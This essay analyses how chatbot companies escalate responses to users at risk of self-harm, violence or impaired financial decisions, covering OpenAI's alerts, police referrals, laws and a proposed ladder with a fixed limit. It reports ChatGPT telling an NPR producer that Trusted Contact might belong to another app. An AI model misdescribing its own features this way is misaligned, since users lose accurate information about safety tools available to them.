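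The suggestion to take a break is based only on time, so a lonely insomniac and a programmer with a deadline get the same message. This hardly matters, because both can ignore it.

ChatGPT refers users who express suicidal intent to a crisis line, which is 988 in the United States and Samaritans in Britain. OpenAI tells users that they don't have to be in immediate danger to contact one, so ChatGPT can reasonably give the number even when the evidence of danger is fairly weak.

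Giving a user a helpline number may achieve very little, though. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29 in February 2025. She had confided in ChatGPT over several months, in conversations that run to nearly 1,800 pages. ChatGPT recommended the 988 helpline, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know that she was suicidal. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to reach a person trained to assess the risk and get them into care. One death can't show how often helpline numbers work, but at that time OpenAI had no higher step for a suicidal adult who did not take up the suggestion.

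ChatGPT also refuses to give instructions for self-harm or violence, and separate software blocks replies that break its rules. In 2025, OpenAI admitted that this software sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI has since reported that newer models followed its policies in about 99 per cent of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86 per cent for an earlier model.

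OpenAI gives ChatGPT short summaries of earlier safety concerns to help it recognise signs of danger that build up slowly. In the company's own tests, the summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some were at least partly wrong. A wrong summary may do more harm than a wrong reply because it can affect later conversations. For example, if a summary describes a novelist as suicidal because of a chapter he pasted in, ChatGPT may continue to treat him as suicidal in later conversations.

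In October 2026, OpenAI announced two steps between refusing a request and banning the user. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. If it ends several chats for that reason, OpenAI may pause the account. A mistaken pause does less harm than a mistaken ban, but a crime writer who spends four evenings on the same murder could trigger a pause. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not defined the warning signs or given figures for ended chats and paused accounts.

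### Alerts to parents

Since September 2025, parents and teenagers have been able to link their ChatGPT accounts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a small team reviews the case if software detects signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone alert, unless the parents have opted out. It does not show them the conversation.

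OpenAI expected some false alarms but thought them better than staying silent, so it set a low threshold for alerting parents. That is reasonable for most families, because parents are already responsible for their child and can find out more by asking. But the harm of a false alarm depends on the family. An alert could do much more harm to a teenager who is miserable because his father hits him than to one who is miserable about exams.

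Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) reports that teenagers can turn the controls off, but OpenAI tells the parent when a teenager unlinks an account.

Reports from late 2026 suggest that OpenAI's alerts to parents often fail. Chakarian (2026) reported the problem in October in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. According to Chip.pl's *OpenAI dba o bezpieczeństwo czy po prostu umywa ręce?* (2026), Common Sense Media found that OpenAI often told parents late, or never, when teenagers had worrying conversations about self-harm, depression or eating disorders. Common Sense Media is an American advocacy group that had helped OpenAI design the controls, and one of its directors had called them "a good starting point". OpenAI's rule covers self-harm and acute distress but does not mention eating disorders. This may explain some of the missing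 alerts, but late alerts about self-harm are harder to excuse.

OpenAI added a separate alert in July 2026 for parents whose teenager loses an account over violence, and is working on one for paused accounts. It also estimates which users are under 18, and in 2025 it planned to apply the teenage settings whenever it was unsure. An adult given those settings by mistake can confirm their age through Persona, an outside company. The low threshold is sensible here because the mistake is fairly easy to correct.

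### Trusted Contact

OpenAI began offering adults a similar alert on 7 May 2026, but only if they set it up themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describe six steps:

1. **Nomination.** The user names one adult in his settings and must give that person's email address. The feature works only on personal accounts.
2. **Acceptance.** The contact has one week to accept. If she declines or does not reply, the user can choose somebody else.
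3. **Detection.** Software looks for signs that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that raises a serious safety concern.
4. **Warning.** ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify his contact, encourages him to get in touch with her himself, and suggests how to begin.
5. **Human review.** Trained reviewers read the conversation and decide whether the concern is serious. OpenAI tries to finish this in under an hour.
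6. **Notice.** The contact gets a short message saying that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way and asking her to check in. OpenAI does not send her any of the conversation.

This rung is well designed in several ways. The user chooses who may hear about him, normally before any crisis, as clients of American brokers do when they name a trusted contact. OpenAI promises to warn him before it sends a conversation for this review, so he knows when it may notify his contact. In the sample notice, OpenAI admits that its software can misread a conversation, so the contact can ask how he is without assuming that he is in danger.

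OpenAI can't take back a notice it has sent to a user's trusted contact, and the contact may tell other people. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises a contact who can't reach the user to consider asking another trusted person to check on him. This is good advice in an emergency, but a user may have agreed to let his sister know, and she may well call the brother he avoids. OpenAI could ask users to name anyone they don't want involved, and tell the contact not to involve those people.

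A user can also remove his contact at any time. If he can do this after the warning but before the reviewers finish, he can stop the notice when he most needs it. Some people would want that freedom, but OpenAI could also offer the option of a two-day delay before a removal takes effect.

These details matter little if people never hear of the feature. In September 2026, NPR tried to find out how OpenAI tells users about it. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never received an alert about it. When a producer opened a new account and spoke to ChatGPT in voice mode, it did not mention the feature. When she asked, ChatGPT replied that she might be thinking of another app. It acknowledged the feature only after the reporter insisted.

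OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact was not yet available by voice, which may explain the confused answers. It said that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature when a user types about suicidal thoughts and significant distress. It reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Nobody NPR checked with had heard about Trusted Contact from OpenAI, though this doesn't establish how many users know about it.

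The experts NPR consulted had mixed views. Wilcox said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, tried it and found the steps simple, but thought they might be harder to follow if she were very upset. People in her support groups, who have had suicidal thoughts or survived attempts, had asked for a contact they could set up in advance while they were thinking clearly.

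Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that the feature would reach people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. People who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, she said, so they may not respond to a chatbot's suggestion to involve a friend. She thought the feature could still help some people, but wanted to see research before believing that it saves lives.

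These views are all reasons to suggest the feature before a user shows signs of distress. A user who already feels like a burden is the least likely to name someone. Suggesting it when a user opens an account would take a minute, imply nothing about their state of mind and require no evidence about them.

### The Tumbler Ridge decision

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada, before taking her own life, according to the police account in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

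OpenAI's vice-president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). Software flagged the account, and reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to inform the police. They found a breach of the rules but no "credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI closed the account and did not inform the police. After the police named the attacker, the company discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

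O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible "several months ago". Reviewers can now find a risk of imminent violence even if a user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She said OpenAI would have referred the account to the police under these criteria.

If OpenAI loosened its criteria for contacting the police several months before the letter of 26 February, it did so before the shooting that month. But it contacted the police about the banned account only after the shooting, so it apparently had not applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. In *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* (2026), Global News asked exactly when the criteria changed. OpenAI had not answered similar questions the day before. A company that lowers its threshold should review recent cases that fell just short of the old one.

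The decision concerned danger to other people, so nobody had to judge whether the attacker was impaired. The case is therefore no guide to when a company should call the police about a user who may harm only himself, and it is even less useful for a user who may give away his savings.

It also doesn't show exactly where the threshold for violence belongs. One account below the old threshold belonged to a future killer, but OpenAI has not said how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone. Suppose there were 1,000 such accounts and only one user went on to attack anybody. Referring them all would be worthwhile only if the one correct referral did more good than the 999 mistaken ones did harm. Many people would accept 999 fruitless police visits to prevent eight deaths. But if a visit would prevent the attack only one time in ten, preventing it would have to do more good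 than 9,990 mistaken referrals would do harm. With 20 similar accounts instead of 1,000, these figures fall to 19 and 190.

The harm of a mistaken referral also varies a lot. It may mean only the nuisance of a short conversation with a friendly officer, but if armed police come to a frightened person's door, someone may be hurt or killed.

O'Leary's assurance is hard to test because anyone who reads the conversations today knows what happened next, and remarks that looked like fantasy in June may now look like plans. OpenAI could check its new criteria more fairly by mixing this account with similar ones and giving them to reviewers who don't recognise it. The test would also show how many harmless users meet the new criteria.

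Even so, OpenAI seems to have had no step between banning a user and contacting the police. More than seven months passed between the ban and the shooting, so the reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent in June. A slower danger leaves time for milder measures, such as a conversation with a crisis worker or a second review a month later. The ban stopped OpenAI from helping her through that account, but it also cut off further evidence about her and gave nobody else a chance to intervene. A ban protects the company's product from misuse, so it is a poor substitute for a step that protects the public.

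### Police referral since Tumbler Ridge

By April 2026, OpenAI had put the looser criteria into its public policy. Under OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers assess flagged accounts in context and pass the most worrying cases to a deeper investigation, which uses "structured criteria" to assess the overall risk. OpenAI has not published these criteria. Users can appeal a ban, but the company describes no way to appeal a referral, and by the time a user learned of the referral, an appeal would be too late.

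Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly apologised for not alerting the police before the shooting. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. As Bot Mutiny notes, it gave no figures for earlier quarters and no breakdown by outcome, so we can't tell whether the new criteria increased referrals or how many were justified. For comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists only 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of the year. OpenAI now often has to decide for itself whether to alert the police about someone.

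It has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". The most useful figures would be the number of accounts it banned for violence but did not refer, and the share of referrals in which the police found no danger. Without these figures, its reviewers will mostly learn about cases where they failed to refer someone who went on to kill, because unnecessary police visits usually don't make the news.

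Futurism raised other objections when OpenAI first described its referrals to police in 2025. It asked how the company would find a user's exact location and how it would guard against "swatters", who could pose as someone else and make violent threats to send the police after that person. A swatter could supply a target, means and timing, so reviewers need some evidence of who is typing as well as a detailed plan.

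In response to the case, David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for a national reporting threshold. He argued that companies can't be trusted to set their own, especially when they face no consequences for failing to meet it. A common rule would stop a company from choosing whichever threshold is easiest for it. But to set the threshold, a government would need the information about similar accounts that OpenAI has not published, and if it acted just after a massacre, it might set the threshold too low.

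OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. It seems to have kept this policy, since its April 2026 account mentions police referral only for harm to others and its October changes concern violence. In September 2025 it said it was working out when to contact the police or other emergency services about teenagers, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent.

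The policy is reasonable, since people who expect a police visit may stop talking about suicide. But it leaves a large gap when an adult in immediate danger has not named a contact, because OpenAI can then only urge him to call for help. OpenAI could let adults agree in advance to a call to the emergency services, just as they can already agree to a message to a friend.

### Other companies

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described a much shorter ladder in December 2025. A small model scans conversations on the company's website for signs of suicidal thoughts or for fiction about suicide or self-harm. If it finds either, a banner offers the user ways to reach a helpline or a trained person. Including fiction guarantees many false alarms. A novelist can easily ignore a banner, but the false alarms would make the same detector a bad basis for messaging users' relatives.

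Anthropic also lets some Claude models end a conversation with a persistently abusive user. When it announced this in August 2025, it said it had told Claude not to do so if a user might be at imminent risk of harming himself or others. OpenAI, by contrast, plans to end chats with users who seem fixated on seriously harming someone. Both approaches are defensible, because ending the chat stops the user from rehearsing an attack with ChatGPT's help but may also leave him with no one trying to calm him down. OpenAI could limit this harm by ending the chat only after giving him a way to reach a person.

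Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, relied on age instead. In November 2025 it stopped letting anyone under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters, whether or not there was evidence that a particular teenager was in danger.

### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs through human-like conversation. To run one, a company must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or talk of harming themselves. The company must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals it made. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person and should take a break.

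New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, similarly requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. Companies must also regularly remind all users that they are not talking to a human.

Each state therefore requires one response to one kind of danger. A company may comply by giving the same phone number to a user who hints at hopelessness and to one who plans suicide tonight. This is a reasonable minimum, because a phone number does little harm to someone who doesn't need it. Neither law specifies when a company should tell a relative or the police. California's annual count will show how often companies gave out a number, but not whether anyone called it.

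Lawsuits may push companies to do more. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026), the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others, and that its agreeable manner reinforces delusions. If a court accepts the claim about delusions, OpenAI will have a strong reason to decide what to do for users who are neither suicidal nor violent.

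In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services that included a ladder of interventions. After two hours of continuous use, the service would have to remind the user to pause. If the user showed signs of a serious risk to their life, health or property, the service would have to comfort them, encourage them to seek help and offer professional assistance. If the user explicitly talked about suicide or self-harm, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The final rules took effect in July 2026, and their wording may differ from the draft's.

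The draft's top step was more intrusive than Trusted Contact because it did not require the user's agreement and left little room to judge how serious he was. A bitter joke about killing himself might have been enough to bring in a stranger and alert his mother. But the draft's middle step covered risks to property, so a service that noticed the danger to the man's savings would have had to offer him help before he sent the money.

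## When is a single fixed line better than a ladder?

China's draft rules used a fixed line for their top step. Any explicit talk of suicide triggered that step, however serious the user was. Such a rule is crude, but it has strengths that a ladder lacks, and they matter most when the response is severe.

### What a fixed line does well

A user can plan around a fixed line if he knows where it is. If a company promises to contact his sister only when he has named her as a contact and says he means to harm himself, he knows what he can say without the company contacting her. With a ladder, he doesn't know which remarks raised the company's estimate that he is impaired, or how close he is to the next rung.

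A fixed line has the advantage of predictability only if it depends on something users can observe, such as their age, a sum of money or an explicit statement. If a company overrides everyone whose probability of impairment is above 50 per cent, the line is fixed, but users cannot tell which side of it they are on.

A fixed line can also treat people more equally. Suppose a model slightly misreads the English of one group of users and puts their probability of impairment at 6 per cent when it should be 4. If the threshold for asking a question is 4.8 per cent, the chatbot would question all of them but not similar users outside the group. With a single threshold of 55 per cent, it would not intervene with any of them. The same bias would do more harm to members of the group who are close to 55 per cent, because the response there is much stronger, but far fewer people are near that threshold.

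A fixed line is also easier to audit. If the line is based on an explicit statement, an inspector checks whether the user made the statement and whether the company acted. With a ladder, she has to judge whether the estimate was reasonable, whether the response fitted it, and whether the company stepped down in time. British gambling companies decide for themselves what counts as a strong indicator of harm, so it is hard to show that they responded too late.

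The strongest argument for a fixed line is that it leaves competent people alone. An adult with legal capacity doesn't have to explain his choices, but a ladder allows small interventions against almost anyone on weak evidence. Suppose a company with 800 million weekly users ran the invented detector, with its 99 per cent specificity, once on each of them. It would flag about 8 million people who are well. Under the ladder, the company would question all of them. Under the single threshold it would question none, because a flag is right only 12 per cent of the time.

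With the invented values, the questions still do more good than harm. Among 100,000 users, they bring 270 units of benefit to the 135 impaired people the detector finds and do 100 units of harm to the roughly 1,000 well people it flags. A defender of the fixed line can reply that this calculation leaves out who is entitled to ask. Most of us accept a question about our health from a friend, but we haven't invited a company to check on us. This objection is fairly weak if the company asks one question, but it is stronger if the company asks twenty.

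### Mild measures that add up

Suppose a novelist sleeps badly and writes about prophets but is perfectly well, and on twenty evenings a chatbot asks him how he is. If each question does 0.1 units of harm and a needless call to his sister does 2, the twenty questions do as much harm as the call. He may also get reminders to take a break, a helpline banner and cautious answers to ordinary questions. Each measure can be justified separately, but nobody has decided whether he should get all of them.

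This argument depends on arithmetic and invented values. To measure the real harm, a company would have to survey unimpaired users whom its chatbot had questioned repeatedly.

A company can reduce the problem by recalculating the benefit before each repeat of a question. If the first question brings an impaired user 2 units of benefit and a repeat brings only 0.2, the threshold for asking rises from 4.8 to 33 per cent. The company could also limit how often the chatbot raises the same worry without new evidence.

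Monitoring is harder to avoid. A company can check each message for an explicit statement and then discard the message, but any scheme that acts on accumulated evidence, including a single threshold based on an estimate, requires a record of what users said on earlier days. A ladder involves more use of that record because the company also has to decide when to step down.

### Will people stop confiding?

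In 1988 Maryland extended its child abuse reporting law to cover adult patients who disclosed child sexual abuse they had committed while in treatment. The Los Angeles Times' *Effectiveness of Making Therapists Report All Child Abuse Questioned* describes research by the psychiatrist Fred Berlin, who found that these disclosures fell from an average of 21 a year to zero. He argued that such laws do little to protect children if they stop abusers from identifying themselves. Comparing the years before and after the law can't rule out other causes or show whether more children were harmed, but the disclosures are unlikely to have stopped by chance.

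Maryland's rule was a fixed line, with a severe response and nothing milder below it, so this doesn't count against ladders. Patients could predict what would happen if they spoke, which gave them a good reason to say nothing.

Research on suicidal thoughts also suggests that people fear the most severe response. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a study of psychotherapy clients in which 70 per cent of those who had concealed suicidal thoughts feared the practical consequences of speaking, chiefly involuntary hospitalisation. Nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller. In *I just held it to myself*, on suicidal thoughts around pregnancy and birth, some participants worried that a clinician would panic and send them straight to hospital without trying therapy or medication first. A ladder could reassure people like them if they believed the clinician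 would use the lower rungs.

Uncertainty about the rules also keeps some people quiet, which is a point in favour of a clear line. Some young adults in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* hid suicidal thoughts because they didn't know what rules a clinician would follow. One student at a university outside her home state hesitated to be honest with a counsellor because she wasn't sure of the reporting laws.

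Even mild responses can discourage people from speaking openly. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* reports two online surveys of people who had experienced depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse or sexual assault. Between 40 and 48 per cent had hidden at least one of these from a clinician. Of those who hid something, more than 70 per cent were embarrassed, and between 53 and 66 per cent didn't want the clinician to judge or lecture them. A chatbot that gives a short lecture after every gloomy remark could also lead people to hide their problems, even if it never threatens them.

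All these people were deciding what to tell a clinician, and users may treat a chatbot differently. Some may confide in it because it can't send them to hospital, so they may become more guarded when they learn that strangers could read what they type. A company could look for this by comparing how often users mention suicidal thoughts before and after it announces a new kind of alert.

### Pressure after a tragedy

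When someone dies, investigators ask why nobody did more. A ladder always has a higher rung that somebody could have used, so the obvious lesson is to use it sooner next time. OpenAI faced this kind of pressure after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

Fixed lines can also move. In 1989, a year after its earlier amendment, Maryland extended the reporting law to cover abuse that took place before the patient entered treatment. But legislators had to amend a statute to do this, so the change was public. A company can make its chatbot more intrusive by editing a prompt, and users may never learn of it. Publishing the line will at least make it harder for the company to move it unnoticed.

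### The right to make mistakes

Some critics reject both a single threshold and a ladder that ends in compulsion. In *General comment No. 1 (2014)*, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interprets the disability convention's guarantee of equal recognition before the law. It distinguishes mental capacity, a person's skill at making decisions, from legal capacity, the ability to hold and exercise rights. Skills vary, but the Committee says that everyone has legal capacity simply by being human, and that a lack of mental capacity, real or perceived, never justifies taking legal capacity away.

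The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects three common grounds for denying someone legal capacity: a diagnosis, a decision with bad consequences, and a failure to understand or weigh information. The third ground is close to the test in the Mental Capacity Act. The Committee objects that this ground is applied to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that it assumes assessors can accurately judge how another person's mind works.

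The Committee wants supported decision-making to replace substitute decision-making, where someone else decides. A person might choose a trusted friend to help him with certain decisions, or a bank might explain a contract in plain language. He can refuse or end this support, and he doesn't have to fail a capacity test to get it. If serious efforts to find out what he wants fail, his supporters should act on the best interpretation of his will and preferences, not on their view of his best interests. The Committee holds that he keeps the right to "take risks and make mistakes", even in a crisis.

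The Committee would probably accept many of the lower rungs of a chatbot's ladder. Explaining to a man that a transfer may be irreversible, or offering to help him write to his sister, is support if he can decline it. The Committee would object to freezing his account because he seems ill, however many thresholds the company used. It also wants states to stop private bodies from interfering with legal capacity. A chatbot's refusal to help with a transfer is less clearly an interference, since the man can still make the transfer himself.

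Critics think the Committee goes too far. *Best interests, benefit, will and preference*, a review of decision-making law in the United Kingdom and Ireland, reports that George Szmukler calls the Committee's position absolutist and at odds with centuries of legal acceptance of involuntary treatment. John Dawson (not the Dawson who criticised the Nuffield ladder) objects that the Convention's rights are ambiguous and sometimes inconsistent, which makes it harder for countries to apply. *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act* describes a related criticism of the social model of disability, which influenced the Convention. Under this model, society causes much of what disables people, and critics say the model neglects how an impairment itself affects a person's life.

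That last complaint applies directly to mania. Suppose a man has saved carefully for twenty years, stops sleeping, and now wants to give everything away tonight. His will is clear and needs no interpretation, but it contradicts what he wanted last month and may want again next month. His supporters could ruin him by following tonight's wish, but following last month's would mean overruling him. The Committee's best answer is advance planning, in which he says while well what should happen later. It says he should choose when the plan takes effect, and that the timing shouldn't depend on a finding that he lacks mental capacity.

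### Weighing the reasons directly

Fogal and Schwan (2023), in *Ditching decision-making capacity*, also want to stop using capacity to settle who decides, but they are much more willing to overrule people. They imagine Hansel and Gretel, two 40-year-olds with a history of moderate paranoia and mania. Each refuses amputation of an infected toe, partly because of paranoid distrust. Hansel has other serious diseases, so another bout of sepsis would almost certainly kill him, but doctors could treat sepsis in Gretel. The two have the same mental abilities and face equally complex choices. Fogal and Schwan think the doctors should overrule Hansel and accept Gretel's refusal.

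Under a sliding scale, doctors reach this result by finding that Hansel lacks capacity and Gretel has it. But his decision is as much his own as hers is, and only the danger differs. Fogal and Schwan argue that the finding of incapacity hides the fact that the doctors are overruling Hansel's autonomous choice in order to save his life. A fixed standard would have to treat the two alike, so either Hansel would probably die or Gretel would lose a toe against her will.

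Under one proposal, doctors would first measure how autonomous a decision is on a scale, using a validated test. They would then openly weigh the result against the patient's welfare and values, the harm that treatment might do, and fairness. The scale measures how far a choice is the patient's own, whereas the formula for action thresholds uses the probability that he is impaired. The difference matters because a company could be certain that a tired man is slightly impaired and still have no good reason to interfere.

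This weighing is more honest than adjusting the meaning of capacity, but it gives a lot of power to whoever does it. A doctor who has to record her reasons and can consult an ethicist may use that power well, but a chatbot company has no validated test of autonomy and may be thinking about lawsuits or bad publicity. Even Fogal and Schwan allow for a fixed line, a level of autonomy above which the patient always decides and other people's weighing can't override the choice. They say that most adults should be able to reach it.

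### A ladder with a fixed limit

A company could combine the two approaches by using graded responses up to a fixed limit. Below the limit, the chatbot may ask a question, give information, suggest a delay, offer a phone number or decline to help with one task. Above it are responses that reach outside the conversation or lock the user out, such as telling a relative, freezing an account or calling the police. The company should need more than a high estimated probability of impairment to use any of these, and it should publish what else it requires. That might be the user's earlier consent, a court order, or an explicit statement of imminent danger to life that a trained reviewer has read and believes.

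This puts the fixed line where predictability matters most. Not knowing whether a chatbot will call your sister is much worse than not knowing whether it will ask how you slept. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, a study of TikTok posts, found that the wish to avoid hospital was the most prominent reason the posts gave for hiding symptoms. It suggests that clinicians and patients set a similar line by agreeing, before a crisis, when a hospital stay would be necessary.

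The limit will sometimes rule out the better response, because sometimes the estimate will be right. With the invented values, freezing an account is better than asking a question when the probability of impairment is above about 60 per cent. If 90 per cent of the users whom the company puts at 90 per cent are impaired, forbidding the freeze loses about 6 units of value per user in that group. If only 30 per cent are, the limit saves almost as much. A company that can't check its estimates against interviews with real users can't tell whether the limit is helping or hurting, so it has a good reason to accept the limit for now.

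### Do advance directives work?

Advance consent is the best way to cross the limit, because the user has agreed to the step. Psychiatrists have tested a similar idea, the psychiatric advance directive, in which a patient writes down while well how he wants to be treated in a crisis. *Advance Statements for Black African and Caribbean people (AdStAC)* traces the idea to Thomas Szasz's 1982 proposal for a "psychiatric will" in which people could refuse coercive treatment in advance. A directive can therefore forbid an intervention as well as authorise one.

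*Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports the most encouraging trial. The trial included 394 people in Lyon, Marseille and Paris who had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder and had been admitted to hospital against their will in the previous year. Peer workers, who have themselves been through mental illness and psychiatric care, offered half of them help in writing a directive. Over the next 12 months, 27.0 per cent of this group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9 per cent of the others.

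The directives may not explain much of this difference. Only 29 people in the first group used one in a crisis, and staff complied with 22 of those, yet the group had about 25 fewer people with a compulsory admission than it would have had at the control group's rate. The meetings with peer workers may have helped in other ways. Patients and their doctors also knew who was in which group, which could have influenced decisions about admission. Nearly as many people went into hospital in the first group as in the control group, 70 compared with 79, so much of the benefit was that more people went in voluntarily.

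A larger English trial found no clear benefit. Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues (2013), in *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment*, assigned 569 people to usual care or to a plan negotiated with their clinicians. Compulsory admission rates were 18 per cent with the plan and 20 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some services had not fully carried out the plans, and some clinicians had made them part of routine meetings that paid little attention to what patients wanted. An earlier review that Tinland and colleagues cite combined five trials and found that advance statements reduced the risk of compulsory admission by 25 per cent.

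Nomura and Kanou (2026), in *Preference-based crisis care is an infrastructure problem*, think the disappointing results reflect how the plans were delivered more than the plans themselves. In one study they cite, staff consulted psychiatric advance directives in only about 20 per cent of crises. They are right that an unread plan can't help anyone. But if supporters blame delivery every time a trial fails, no trial can count against the plans. To avoid this, researchers would have to define good delivery beforehand and then see whether plans work where services achieve it.

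A chatbot company would find delivery easier in one respect because it can store a user's instructions in the system that has to follow them. Getting people to write instructions is harder. In the French trial, 55 per cent of people offered a peer worker completed a directive, compared with 7 per cent of those only given information about directives. This is another reason to suggest a feature like Trusted Contact when someone opens an account. Users could also set the trigger in their own words, so someone who has had manic episodes might write, "Tell my sister if I stop sleeping and start giving money away."

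He may try to withdraw the instruction when he becomes ill, so the company could offer him the same optional two-day delay that would suit Trusted Contact. Without the delay, his instruction may fail in the situation he wrote it for. Some people will think his present wish should always win, and the Committee's insistence that a person can end his support at any time favours their view.

### Safeguards on both sides of the limit

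Consent doesn't prevent mistakes, and most users will never give it. The company therefore needs other safeguards, most of which already exist in some form elsewhere.

| Safeguard | What the company would do | Where something similar exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice and reasons | Tell the user what it has done and why | Scotland and Victoria have ways to record or explain departures from an advance statement, as Nomura and Kanou note |
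| Human review | Have a trained person read the conversation before any step above the limit | OpenAI's reviewers do this before they message a trusted contact |
| Expiry | End each restriction on a set date unless new evidence justifies renewing it | American brokers' holds have time limits |
| Appeal | Let the user challenge a decision, alone or with a helper | The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants people to be able to challenge interference with their legal capacity in court |
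| Published error rates | Report how often its interventions were mistaken | Nomura and Kanou want services to record how often staff override a plan and why |

These safeguards can easily become formalities. A reviewer should read the conversation before she sees the score, because she may just agree with a score of 90 per cent if she sees it first. A notice that mentions only "unusual activity" is useless because it doesn't tell the user enough to correct a mistake. An appeal should go to somebody who didn't make the original decision, and it should be quick, because a man whose rent is due on Friday isn't helped by winning his appeal the following month.

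Some restrictions should expire quickly even if nobody appeals, because some of the people the company is trying to protect are among the least likely to complain. One day may be long enough for a refusal to help with a transfer. The company can refuse again the next day if the reasons still apply, but it should have to review them first.

Error rates are the hardest of these to report accurately, because the company rarely learns what became of a user. It would need to ask a sample of users later, with their permission, whether an intervention was justified. It would also need to sample users it left alone, to find out how many it missed. The people who agree to answer may differ from those who don't, but rough figures would still be better than none.

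### The man with the savings

Suppose the company puts the probability of impairment at 6 per cent when the man asks for help on the tenth evening. The chatbot asks one question while helping him: "Where is the money going, and could you get it back if your plans changed?" It doesn't mention his health. If he says he is going to Malawi with his church, it finishes the task and lowers the estimate.

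A defender of fixed lines would say that the chatbot shouldn't have asked, because 94 of every 100 people in his position are well. The company could partly answer this objection by having the chatbot ask everyone who wants to move a large sum. He would no longer be singled out, but the chatbot would interrupt far more people. Whether that is fairer depends on whether it's better to bother everyone slightly or to single out fewer people.

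Suppose he answers that he can't say who will receive the money, that it has to leave tonight, and that he no longer needs sleep. The company raises its estimate to 40 per cent. The chatbot tells him that secrecy and hurry are common in fraud, that it is concerned about his sleep, and that waiting two days would give him time to check. It gives him the number of his bank's fraud team and offers to help him write a message to his sister, which he would have to send himself. These suggestions are useful whether he is manic or being defrauded.

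If the person agreed while well that the company could contact his sister about money, a reviewer may now read the conversation. The reviewer should warn him before sending his sister anything, and tell her only that he asked for someone to check on him. Without that agreement, the company contacts nobody.

People will disagree about whether the chatbot should still explain how to make the transfer that evening. Explaining may help an ill man lose his savings, but refusing would turn away six people who are well for every four who are impaired. An explanation he could find on his bank's website does little extra harm, so there is a reasonable case for giving it. The case is much weaker if he wants help getting round a fraud warning.

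Finally, suppose he waits, but by the thirteenth evening he has quit his job and not slept for four nights. He says he has never felt better, and that the last time he felt like this he ended up in hospital. The company puts the probability that he is impaired at 90 per cent. The chatbot now declines to help with the transfer and tells him why: "You've said this is how you felt before you last went into hospital. If I've misunderstood, please tell me." It urges him to call his doctor that day, offers to help him prepare for the call, and keeps talking to him if he wants. It also tells him that the refusal lasts until the next evening and explains how to ask a person to review it.

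The company still doesn't ask his bank to freeze the account unless he agreed to that in advance. He can send the money himself through his bank's app, and if he is ill, he may lose everything. Somebody who has watched a relative go through this will find the limit hard to defend. Fogal and Schwan's approach might support stepping in, if losing his savings is grave enough to outweigh whatever autonomy he still has. Others will think even the refusal goes too far, because he is an adult and the money is his.

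His bank is better placed to protect him than the chatbot company, because it can see the payment and delay it. A one-day hold on all large first payments would cover his, but if he still wants to send the money afterward, the bank will have to decide whether to let him.
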